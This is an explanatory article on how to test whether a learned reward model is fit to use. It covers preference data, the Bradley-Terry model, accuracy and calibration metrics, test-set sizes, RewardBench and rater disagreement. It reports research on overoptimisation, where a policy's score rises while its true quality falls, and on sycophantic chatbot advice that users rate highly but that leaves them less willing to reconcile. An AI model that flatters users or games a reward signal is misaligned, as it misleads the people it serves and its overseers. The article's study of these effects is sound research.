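# How to tell when a learned reward model is good enough to deploy

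## What a reward model is and why helpfulness has no answer key

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much people would like that answer. Developers of AI assistants use these numbers to train language models, choose among several drafts of an answer and filter training data. Most of this is based on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began with simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and spread to chat assistants a few years later. Developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written specifications, but human feedback is still central, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use Anthropic's assistant Claude.

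A faulty reward model trains the language model to behave in the wrong way, so a developer needs to check the reward model before relying on it. But it is hard to find a standard to check it against.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

OpenAI's InstructGPT is old but still a clear worked example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next word of a text, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to some of roughly 13,000 training prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate such answers.

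Raters (people who judge answers) then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair, labeled with the answer the rater preferred, is called a preference pair. The team fitted a reward model to these pairs. The reward model was a language model with six billion parameters, with its last layer removed so that it produced a single score instead of a next word.

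The last step was to train the policy, the language model that writes the answers, to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model's scores replaced the raters' judgments. The method worked well enough to set the pattern for the field. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

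### The Bradley-Terry model

How does a pile of choices become a score? The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It treats each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as having a score $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depend on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

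If two answers score the same, the formula gives 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that raters really made look as probable as possible. Write $y_w$ for the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ for the other one. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

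where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all preference pairs. Suppose the model scores one answer 3.2 and the other 2.2. If the rater chose the first, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the rater chose the second, it adds 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other.

Now add 100 to both scores. The gap is still 1, the prediction is still 73% and the loss is the same as before. This holds for any amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, because it cancels:

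$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_w)+c(x)] - [r(x,y_l)+c(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

So no number of comparisons can determine where a reward model's zero lies, and the zero can differ from prompt to prompt. Shifting it doesn't matter for training either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward models lead to the same best policy if they differ only by a constant for each prompt, because that constant is the same whatever the policy writes.

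A reward model learns from comparisons, so its scores are only relative, and this matters for validation. A score of 4 does not mean "good", and an answer to a tax question that scores 4 is not necessarily better than a sonnet that scores 2. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero, which is convenient but does not measure how good those answers were. A rule such as "release anything above 3" has no basis until someone ties the scores to something outside the comparisons. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a question-and-answer text on fast decision models, recommends an extra calibration step when a score controls a safety gate. If both answers in a pair are bad, the rater still picks one, and the reward model learns only which was less bad.

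The formula is also an assumption about how people choose. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested it on people comparing short stretches of play in a simple grid game. The standard approach assumes that people prefer the stretch that collects more reward. Assuming instead that they prefer the stretch closer to the best available decisions predicted their choices better. The two assumptions are equivalent when both stretches start in the same place and run to the end with no element of chance, as two complete answers to one prompt do. The objection is stronger for long conversations, where a rater judges one turn and the consequences come later.

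### Putting the scores to work

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy itself doesn't change. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic project, mostly used n = 16.

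Policy-gradient training samples answers, scores them, and adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, is the best-known method of this type.

Left alone, such training can carry the policy far from the kind of text on which anyone tested the reward model. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over answers the trained policy $\pi$ writes, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training, and it equals zero if nothing has changed. The full objective is to maximise

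$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution: the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

Under that solution, a small $\beta$ greatly amplifies differences in score. Suppose the starting policy writes two answers equally often and their scores differ by 1, so that about 27% of raters' choices would go to the lower-scoring one. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy writes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so about 22,000 times as often. The smaller $\beta$ turns a mild majority preference into a near-total one, and it amplifies the gap just as much if the gap was a mistake. *AI Alignment From Social Choice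 Perspectives* (2026), a survey, warns about the same effect for errors that look minor when the reward model is fitted. If optimisation goes far enough, true quality can fall while the score keeps rising, which is known as overoptimisation.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above so that $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ serves as the score, and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Some newer reward models also depart from the 2022 recipe by writing out a judgement in words before giving a score or a verdict, which takes more computation per answer. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines this approach with plain scoring.

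### A sum and a letter

Suppose a user asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A short program can check whether the response gives the correct answer, 5,050, and the result does not depend on who asked, who is judging or how pleasant the explanation was. Such checks are still imperfect. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) note in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that automatic rewards for mathematics usually skip the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that tests for computer code are never complete. But these are faults in checking something definite, and a developer can find and repair them with more effort.

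Suppose a man lent his sister money for a car two years ago, has heard little from her since, and asks an assistant to help him write to her. No program can check the reply, however much effort the developer puts in, because there is no agreed fact for it to compute. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a rater's preference is not authoritative in the way the correct answer to a maths problem is, and that two reasonable raters may disagree.

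People still have views about which letter is better, and some letters are plainly awful. But because there is no answer key, anyone who wants to measure a reward model's accuracy must first decide whose judgement counts, and at what moment.

### Candidate standards for helpfulness

Say the assistant offers the man three drafts. The first is firm and eloquent, and sets out what his sister owes and how patient he has been. The second is friendly and proposes monthly repayments. The third is four lines long. It asks how she is and suggests a phone call, but doesn't mention money.

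The man immediately picks the firm draft, because it says what he has wanted to say for two years. A panel of hired raters, who know nothing about him beyond the prompt, prefers the repayment plan because it is polite and complete and does what he asked. A family mediator would send the four-line draft. He sends the firm one, and the money arrives within a week, but his sister does not come for Christmas. By spring he thinks he should have driven over to see her instead of writing. Comparing the drafts could not have identified that option, because it was not among them.

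The outcome doesn't settle which draft was best. The firm letter did very well if the aim was the money and badly if it was the family, and nobody can know what the other two drafts would have done.

Any of these verdicts could be the standard for helpfulness: the user's immediate choice, a majority of raters, an expert, the user's later view, or the outcome. These standards have counterparts in philosophy. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguished several things an AI system might align with, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and values. This literature calls immediate choices revealed preferences, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the standard case against relying on them alone: they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful, or adapted to bad circumstances. The user's later view is closer to an informed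 preference, which is what a person would want if they were rational and knew the facts. The outcome is closer to the person's interests, but *Position* (2024), a paper on human-AI alignment, lists the objection that a person can have an interest in stealing.

The divergence also appears when people get advice about real quarrels. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In one, people read advice about a made-up quarrel; in the other, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. In each experiment, some people received advice that took their side and others did not. People rated the advice that took their side about 9% higher in quality in both experiments, but it left them less willing to repair the relationship, by 28% with the made-up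 quarrels and 10% with the real ones. The experiments measured stated intentions, not what people later did. Still, a reward model fitted to those quality ratings would favour the advice that left people less willing to reconcile.

Sharma and colleagues found cases much like the letter to the sister. In around 50 of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, users had sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that the assistant drafted or coached, and many soon wished they had not. Some wrote, "It wasn't me". Conversations in which the assistant might take over a personal decision like this received thumbs-up ratings at above the usual rate, but the rate was far below usual when there were signs that the user had acted on the help and regretted it. Immediate and later judgments of the same sort of help were therefore opposed. The ratings are weak evidence of how common such regret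 is, because the users who came back to complain are surely a small and unusual fraction.

Ratings given right after a conversation can miss differences in how helpful a chatbot was. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a setting where the outcome could be checked. In the study, 200 people shopped in a simulated store with help from a chatbot that could see product features they could not. One chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after a simulation of what happened next. A language model playing the customer supplied the training ratings for both. On a five-point scale, shoppers initially rated the two chatbots 3.74 and 3.69. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's stayed at 3.71. Buyers wanted to return the item 64% of the time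 with the first chatbot and 23% of the time with the second.

Outcomes may be the right standard for judging help with shopping, but they are harder to use for personal advice. Someone who buys a television finds out within a week whether it has the resolution they asked for. The outcome of personal advice arrives late, depends on other people, and may be hard to see at all. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after conversations of just 20 minutes. According to Sharma and colleagues, the same experiment found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. Whether that makes the advice unhelpful is debatable, since plenty of useful advice doesn't change how people answer a well-being questionnaire.

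In practice, developers have usually used the raters' standard because it is cheap and quick. Ouyang and colleagues warned that their raters had not written the prompts and could misread what the user wanted. Most comparisons had a label from only one rater. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" means and did not expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Raters also disagree, and fitting one score to all of them settles their disagreements without anyone deciding how. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a hidden social welfare function, the economist's term for a rule that weighs one person's interests against another's.

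A reward model's accuracy is always measured against a chosen standard, such as the judgments of hired raters. A model that predicts those judgments very well may still predict users' later opinions poorly.

### Two decisions called deployment

People speak of "deploying" a reward model in two senses, and the evidence that supports one can be nearly worthless for the other.

Deploying a reward model can mean approving its scores for training a policy, choosing among drafts or filtering data. The model must rank answers well enough for that job, including the answers the policy will produce as training changes it. The developer can often recover from an error at this stage by discarding the trained policy and starting again.

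In the other sense, a developer releases a policy trained with the reward model. The developer then needs to examine the policy's own answers to judge whether they are good. The policy's mistakes reach users, some of whom will act on them.

A good result on the first question does not settle the second. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than a hundred reward models on a common test and then used some of them in training. Picking the top scorer did not ensure a good policy, and results could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different families of base model. Shang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory, finding that a reward's usefulness depends heavily on the initial policy and the training algorithm. A mediocre reward model may also leave an initially good policy fit for release if training optimizes against it only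 lightly.

The two decisions are closest when a product runs best-of-n live, because the reward model then helps pick every answer a user sees. Approving it for that use amounts to releasing it. With DPO there is no separate reward model to approve, so the developer only has to decide whether to release the trained model.

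## Scoring a reward model against held-out human judgements

Once a developer has decided whose judgment counts, the easiest way to check a reward model is to run it on pairs of answers those people have already compared and count how often it scores the preferred answer higher. The pairs must not have been used in its training, because a model can reproduce memorised labels and still fail on new prompts. The test runs in minutes, so nearly all the work is in choosing the pairs, which is also where most errors can occur.

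### Building the test set

Prompts should come from the people the assistant will serve and roughly match the mix they send. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of theirs from OpenAI's customers. They removed near-duplicates by checking for long shared openings, and took at most 200 prompts from any one customer so that a few heavy users could not dominate. A random sample can still contain too few prompts on a rare topic to show much about it. If 2% of an assistant's prompts are about medicines, 1,000 random prompts will include only about 20 of them. The developer can collect 500 more prompts about medicines, report their score separately and give the topic a weight of 2% in the overall figure.

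A reward model's score can depend heavily on which models wrote the test answers. *RewardBench: Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the first public benchmark for reward models, includes pairs that set answers from GPT-4 Turbo against answers from the far weaker Alpaca 7B. The five leading reward models scored between 97% and 99% on the section that contained these pairs. In best-of-n sampling or training, a reward model has to distinguish between answers from the same policy, which is much harder. A developer testing a reward model for its own use should therefore take most of the answers from the policy it means to train.

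A comparison between reward models from different makers needs answers from a wider range of language models, because reward models tend to favour answers from their own model family. Malik and colleagues collected answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu each ranked their own family's answers slightly higher than the other reward models did. If Llama wrote most of the better answers in a test, reward models built on Llama would get inflated scores.

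Raters then compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. This saves effort, but it makes the test somewhat easier than real use, because an assistant can't skip its users' unclear prompts.

Raters call some comparisons a tie, and testers often drop them. Suppose raters call 200 of 1,000 pairs a tie and the reward model gets 560 of the other 800 right. Its accuracy is 70% if testers drop the ties and 66% if each tie counts as half right. Neither method penalises a reward model for scoring one of two equally good answers far above the other, and training would amplify that gap. Judge models, which are language models prompted to compare or grade answers, also produce ties. When Malik and colleagues asked judge models for marks out of ten, the models often gave several answers the same mark, so a correct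 answer that shared first place with one other earned half a point.

### Keeping the test apart from training

All the pairs from one prompt belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. When a rater ranks nine answers to a prompt, holding out a random tenth of all pairs puts some of the resulting 36 in the training set and others in the test set. The reward model is then tested on answers whose rough ranking it has already learned. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, which also keeps one person's variations on the same request together.

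Raters need to be held out too, and InstructGPT is the precedent. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained a reward model on labels from four groups and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had served as the test, using three random seeds. Accuracy was 72.4% on raters whose labels were in the training data and 69.6% on held-out raters. Most of what the reward models learned therefore carried over to new raters, and 2.8 points of accuracy were specific to the raters they were trained on.

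This result is reassuring, but it covers only a narrow question, because one company had hired all these raters, given them the same screening test and the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second set of raters without the screening test, but used them to judge the finished policies rather than the reward model. The experiment therefore can't show how well the reward model would have predicted the judgements of OpenAI's customers.

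A developer can also exclude one language model's answers from the reward model's training data and test on those. If agreement with human judgements drops sharply on these answers, this suggests that the reward model has learned the habits of particular language models as well as what makes an answer good. This matters because, as the policy is trained, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from.

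Splitting the labels by date comes closest to real use. For example, a developer might train on labels collected up to June and test on July's, which cover new topics and answers from newer models. Fresh data also protects against leaks, since a public test can end up in later models' training data. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took their human labels from a website that collects votes continuously, partly so they could replace the test set when it went stale.

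### Accuracy, log loss, Brier score and calibration

Accuracy uses only the order of two scores. But the Bradley-Terry formula also turns the gap between them into a probability, and three other measures test whether those probabilities are any good. For pair $i$, let $p_i$ be the predicted chance that the rater chooses the first answer, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the rater did so and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ pairs,

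$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[z_i\log p_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-p_i)\big], \qquad \text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - z_i)^2$$

Log loss is the training loss computed on held-out pairs. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. Lower is better for both. Either formula can represent a tie as $z_i = 0.5$, in which case a reward model does best by giving the two answers equal scores.

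Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and the rates at which raters choose. To measure it, the developer sorts the pairs into bins by the probability $q_i$ that the model gives to its own favoured answer. Among pairs with a prediction near 80%, raters should have chosen the favoured answer about 80% of the time. The calibration error is the average mismatch, weighted by the size of each bin $B_k$:

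$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\Big|\,\text{average } q_i \text{ in } B_k \;-\; \text{share of } B_k \text{ the model got right}\,\Big|$$

Five invented reward models, tested on the same 1,000 pairs, show how the measures come apart.

| Reward model | Its predictions | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% on every pair | 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0 |
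| Steady | 70% on every pair | 70% | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 95% on every pair | 70% | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Discerning | 90% on half the pairs, barely over 50% on the rest, and right at those rates | 70% | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Ten blunders | Like Steady, but ten of its errors have a score gap of 20 | 70% | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the last four models. Calibration error identifies Overconfident, but it is a poor measure of quality by itself, because Coin flip is perfectly calibrated and useless. Log loss and the Brier score both rank Discerning first because it distinguishes the pairs it can judge from those it can't.

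Ten blunders is the row where log loss and the Brier score disagree. A confident error on one pair adds at most 1 to the Brier score before averaging, but a gap of 20 in the wrong direction adds 20 to log loss, so ten such pairs out of 1,000 make this model's log loss worse than Coin flip's. If the ten labels were misclicks, log loss exaggerates the model's faults. If the labels were correct, the developer should examine those pairs first, because optimisation amplifies very large gaps.

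Overconfident is easy to repair. Dividing all its scores by about 3.5 turns it into Steady without changing any ranking. The fault is harmless in best-of-n, which would choose the same answers before and after the repair. It is harmful in training with a KL penalty, because scores 3.5 times too large have the same effect as a penalty 3.5 times too weak.

Public benchmarks mostly report accuracy. Frick and colleagues report a Brier score, but it compares a reward model's ranking of 20 language models with users' ranking. It doesn't assess the probabilities the reward model assigns on single pairs, so a developer who wants a Brier score for those has to compute it.

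### How many pairs are enough

Suppose a reward model gets 700 of 1,000 pairs right. Another 1,000 pairs from the same source would give a slightly different count. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of the accuracy $a$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 1.45 \text{ points}$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or about 2.8 points, on either side. The true accuracy could plausibly be anything from 67.2% to 72.8%. Halving the interval takes four times as many pairs.

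More often the developer wants to know which of two reward models is better. It pays to test both on the same pairs, because then only the pairs on which they disagree can separate them. Say they disagree on a fifth. A two-point gap on 1,000 pairs means that the first model was right on 110 of the 200 disputed pairs and the second on 90. A fair coin tossed 200 times gives a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time, so this is thin evidence. With $d$ for the share of disputed pairs and $g$ for the gap, the number of pairs at which the gap reaches the usual 5% level is

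$$N \approx \frac{1.96^2\,(d - g^2)}{g^2} = \frac{3.84\times(0.2-0.0004)}{0.0004} \approx 1{,}900$$

If the true gap is two points, testing both models on the same 1,900 pairs will detect it only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 3,900 pairs. Testing the models on separate sets would take roughly 4,000 pairs each just for an observed gap of two points to be significant at the 5% level.

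All this assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same ranking are correlated. Ouyang and colleagues found the correlation so strong that shuffling the pairs together as separate examples made the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data. A thousand pairs from rankings of nine answers come from only 28 prompts. If the reward model's successes and failures within a prompt have a correlation of just 0.1, the interval widens from 2.8 points to 6. Resampling whole prompts when estimating the error accounts for this correlation. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for its rankings of language models.

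Picking the best of many reward models by their test scores also inflates the winner's score. If 20 reward models with a true accuracy of 70% were each tested on 1,000 pairs, and their errors were independent, the highest score would average nearly 73% by luck. When the models are tested on the same pairs, their errors overlap, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. Developers therefore need one set of pairs for choosing a reward model and another, used only once, for reporting its accuracy.

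### RewardBench and its successor

In early 2024, popular new preference datasets came without test sets, so developers of open reward models relied on test sets from earlier projects. RewardBench offered 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer: 358 for ordinary chat, 456 for harder chat, 740 for safety and 1,431 for reasoning. Most of the material came from existing evaluations. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs with a subtle but verifiable reason for the choice, such as working code beside the same code with a bug. The older human-preference test sets formed a fifth section, which counted half as much as each of the others in the final score.

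The best reward model in the 2024 paper scored 89.0 overall and 76.8 on harder chat. The scores by category were more informative than the overall score. Starling-RM-34B, another high scorer, got 97% on ordinary chat but only 31% on pairs whose rejected answer addressed a similar but different question, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

RewardBench became the most widely used test of its kind, and developers seem to have tuned their models to it. When Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in 2025, they compared models' scores on the two versions. The scores correlated strongly for reward models they had trained themselves, but less strongly for models from other developers. Those developers could have chosen data and settings that raised the old score without improving the model more generally. Malik and colleagues rightly call the weaker correlation only a potential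 sign of tuning, because the outside models were also built in more varied ways, which alone could explain it.

Reward models also scored about 20 points lower on the new test, RewardBench 2, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because some of the drop comes from the test's format. A reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four. A model that wins 90% of its comparisons would beat all three wrong answers only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time if the comparisons were independent. The real effect of the format is smaller because the comparisons share a right answer.

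The new test has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished requests that real users had sent to chatbots, and Malik and colleagues checked for overlap with 20 common evaluations. The answers come from 20 language models and some human writers. The overall score is the plain average of six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | Score of the best model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
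| Factuality | 475 | Two judge models agree that it is accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a constraint | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | It matches the majority of sampled answers, with a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It declines where a written rubric calls for that | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the prompt, while the others answer an altered one | 98.4 |
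| Ties | 102 | It is on a hand-checked list of valid answers | 81.2 |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall score in the paper, 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge model, scored 79.5. On precise instructions, the two were 4.4 points apart, a difference of seven prompts. The overall score weights every domain equally, whatever its size, so each of those prompts counts three times as much as a prompt in Focus.

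The ties test checks how a reward model scores equally good answers, which an evaluation that drops ties can't measure. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven right answers and many wrong ones. A reward model gets credit if every right answer outscores every wrong one, and further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. Suppose it gives red 5, green 2.1 and brown 2. The order is correct, but a policy trained on those scores would say "red" almost every time.

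Few of the labels in RewardBench 2 record anyone's preference. Malik and colleagues avoided preferences because they are subjective, and left out categories of safety prompts where people disagree about what an assistant should do. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a reward model can detect a definite fault.

### User votes and checkable answers

Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark Frick and colleagues built in 2024, tests the two things separately. One half consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. To select these votes, they sampled 50,000 comparisons so that 20 leading models appeared equally often, removed duplicates, personal information and harmful content, and drew the final set from the rest. The votes came from 6,120 people and covered more than 121 languages, with a little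 over half in English. In October 2024, the best reward model agreed with 66.6% of the votes that were not ties, and the best panel of judge models agreed with 68.6%.

The other half uses tasks that a program can mark: general knowledge, maths, science, coding and following exact instructions. Frick and colleagues had four language models each write 32 answers to a prompt. They generally discarded prompts on which a model was right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, which left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers. The accuracy test uses five pairs of answers from each prompt, with one right and one wrong answer in each pair. The best reward model averaged 69%, scoring 79% on competition maths and 59% on difficult science questions.

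Frick and colleagues acknowledge that using such pairs to test a model of human preference assumes an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. Where that holds, checkable tasks have three advantages. A perfect score is possible, whereas raters disagree too much for any reward model to reach 100% on votes. A developer can make thousands of pairs from its own policy's answers without paying raters. Fluent wrong answers also count as wrong, even when people like them.

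A checker that tests only whether the sum is right will pass irrelevant algebra as readily as an explanation a child could follow. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists creative writing, open-ended questions and complex work by AI agents among the tasks that lack this kind of check.

Checkable rules can conflict with answer quality. For the precise-instructions domain, Malik and colleagues added constraints such as answering without the letter "u", and it was not obvious that a poor answer that followed the rule was better than a good one that broke it. They took all the answers to a prompt from the same language model to keep quality similar, and dropped the strictest constraints because they lowered the quality of the answers too much.

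How closely the two kinds of score agree depends on which reward models you compare. Malik and colleagues trained 17 reward models, whose scores on the two halves of Preference Proxy Evaluations had a correlation of 0.93. But three of the 17 were trained with some labels deliberately reversed, and models that poor do badly on any test, which raises the correlation. Without those three, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.6. Failure on checkable tasks is a good reason to reject a reward model for an assistant that will answer factual questions, but success is only limited evidence of how the model would rank the three letters to the sister.

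### Scores in 2026

In June 2026, Li and colleagues tested two reward models against real votes, using the same pairs for both and excluding ties. One was a private model from Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, and the other was a public model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The ranges below are 95% intervals, calculated as if the pairs were independent.

| Prompts | Pairs | Arena's reward model | Public reward model |
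|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% ± 6.2 | 57.3% ± 6.9 |
| Maths | 120 | 87.5% ± 5.9 | 70.8% ± 8.1 |
| Other expert topics | 200 | 71.5% ± 6.3 | 65.5% ± 6.6 |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% ± 4.4 | 59.6% ± 5.0 |

Over all 891 pairs, Arena's model was right about 75% of the time and the public one about 62%. The gap is far too large to be luck, but its cause is less clear. Arena trained its model on more than five million human preference pairs, and if many came from its own site, the model had plenty of data from which to learn what that site's visitors like. Some of the researchers behind the paper work at Arena, and although they describe the votes as held out, they don't explain how they kept them separate from the training pairs.

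The public model had scored 78.4 on RewardBench 2, where guessing scores about 25, and was among the best in that paper. On everyday requests, where guessing would score 50%, it agreed with fewer than 60% of users' votes. It identified off-topic answers nearly every time, but when both answers were reasonable, it was not much better than chance at predicting which one people would choose.

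## How rater disagreement limits the score a reward model can reach

A score just under 60% on everyday requests could mean that the public reward model was poor, or that users were too divided for anyone to predict their votes much better. Here the main cause must be the reward model, because Arena's own model predicted 74% of the same votes. But a developer often has no better model for comparison, and needs another way to estimate the highest score that rater disagreement allows. The usual starting point is how often two raters agree.

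### How often raters agree

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired raters to compare summaries of Reddit posts. These raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time on a subset of the comparisons, so inexperience was not the main cause of the disagreement.

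The InstructGPT raters who passed a screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, hired without the test, agreed 77.3%. In Anthropic's early project, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites that 63% as agreement between annotators, but the figure compares researchers with crowdworkers, and the two groups may have had different ideas of helpfulness.

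Newer datasets have several labels per pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters scoring each answer from 1 to 5, and MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement between the individual labels with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large differences more heavily than small ones. Kappa was 0.39 for HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for MultiPref. On 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, raters favoured opposite answers and at least one of them felt strongly. The original public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, so a test drawn from it is easier than one drawn from the full set. Wang and colleagues report that substantial disagreement remains in its successor, HelpSteer3, even after careful filtering.

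Experts disagree too. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and they agreed more often on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

### From agreement to a ceiling

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) presents two pairs of Reddit summaries, each pair with 22 votes. The votes split 11 to 11 between two summaries of a post about a road trip, and 22 to 0 between two summaries of a post about dating a married man. A reward model can predict every vote on the second pair, but it will get 11 of the 22 votes on the first pair wrong whichever summary it prefers.

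Suppose a fraction $p$ of raters prefers the first answer in a pair. Two raters drawn at random agree if both prefer the first answer or both prefer the second, so

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If a fraction $p$ of raters prefer the first response in a pair, a model predicting one rater's label does best by choosing the more popular response, and is then right with probability $\max(p,\,1-p)$. The average of this probability over all test pairs is the agreement ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach against those labels.

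The same agreement rate between two raters can correspond to different ceilings. Suppose the rate is 68%. If every pair of responses divides raters 80 to 20, the agreement rate is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$ and the ceiling is 80%. If raters are unanimous on 36% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the agreement rate is still $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$, but the ceiling is only 68%.

These two cases are the extremes. For an agreement rate $A$, the ceiling $C$ always satisfies

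$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \sqrt{\tfrac12\big(A - \tfrac12\big)}$$

The left inequality holds because $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ is a weighted average of $p$ and $1-p$, and an average can't exceed the larger of the two. The ceiling equals the right side when every pair is equally contested.

The agreement rate is the lowest value the ceiling on a reward model's score could have, although people often treat it as the highest. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* calls its agreement rate of 71.4% a practical upper bound, and concludes that its model, which scores 65.7%, fails mostly on ambiguous pairs. But that agreement rate allows a ceiling as high as 82.7%, which would leave the model 17 points short.

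| Test pairs | Two raters agree | Possible ceiling | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries from a model trained only on examples | 68.6% | 68.6–80.5% | 70.8% |
| Reddit summaries from a policy trained on human feedback | 60.4% | 60.4–72.8% | 62.3% |
| InstructGPT answers | 72.6% | 72.6–83.6% | 72.4% |
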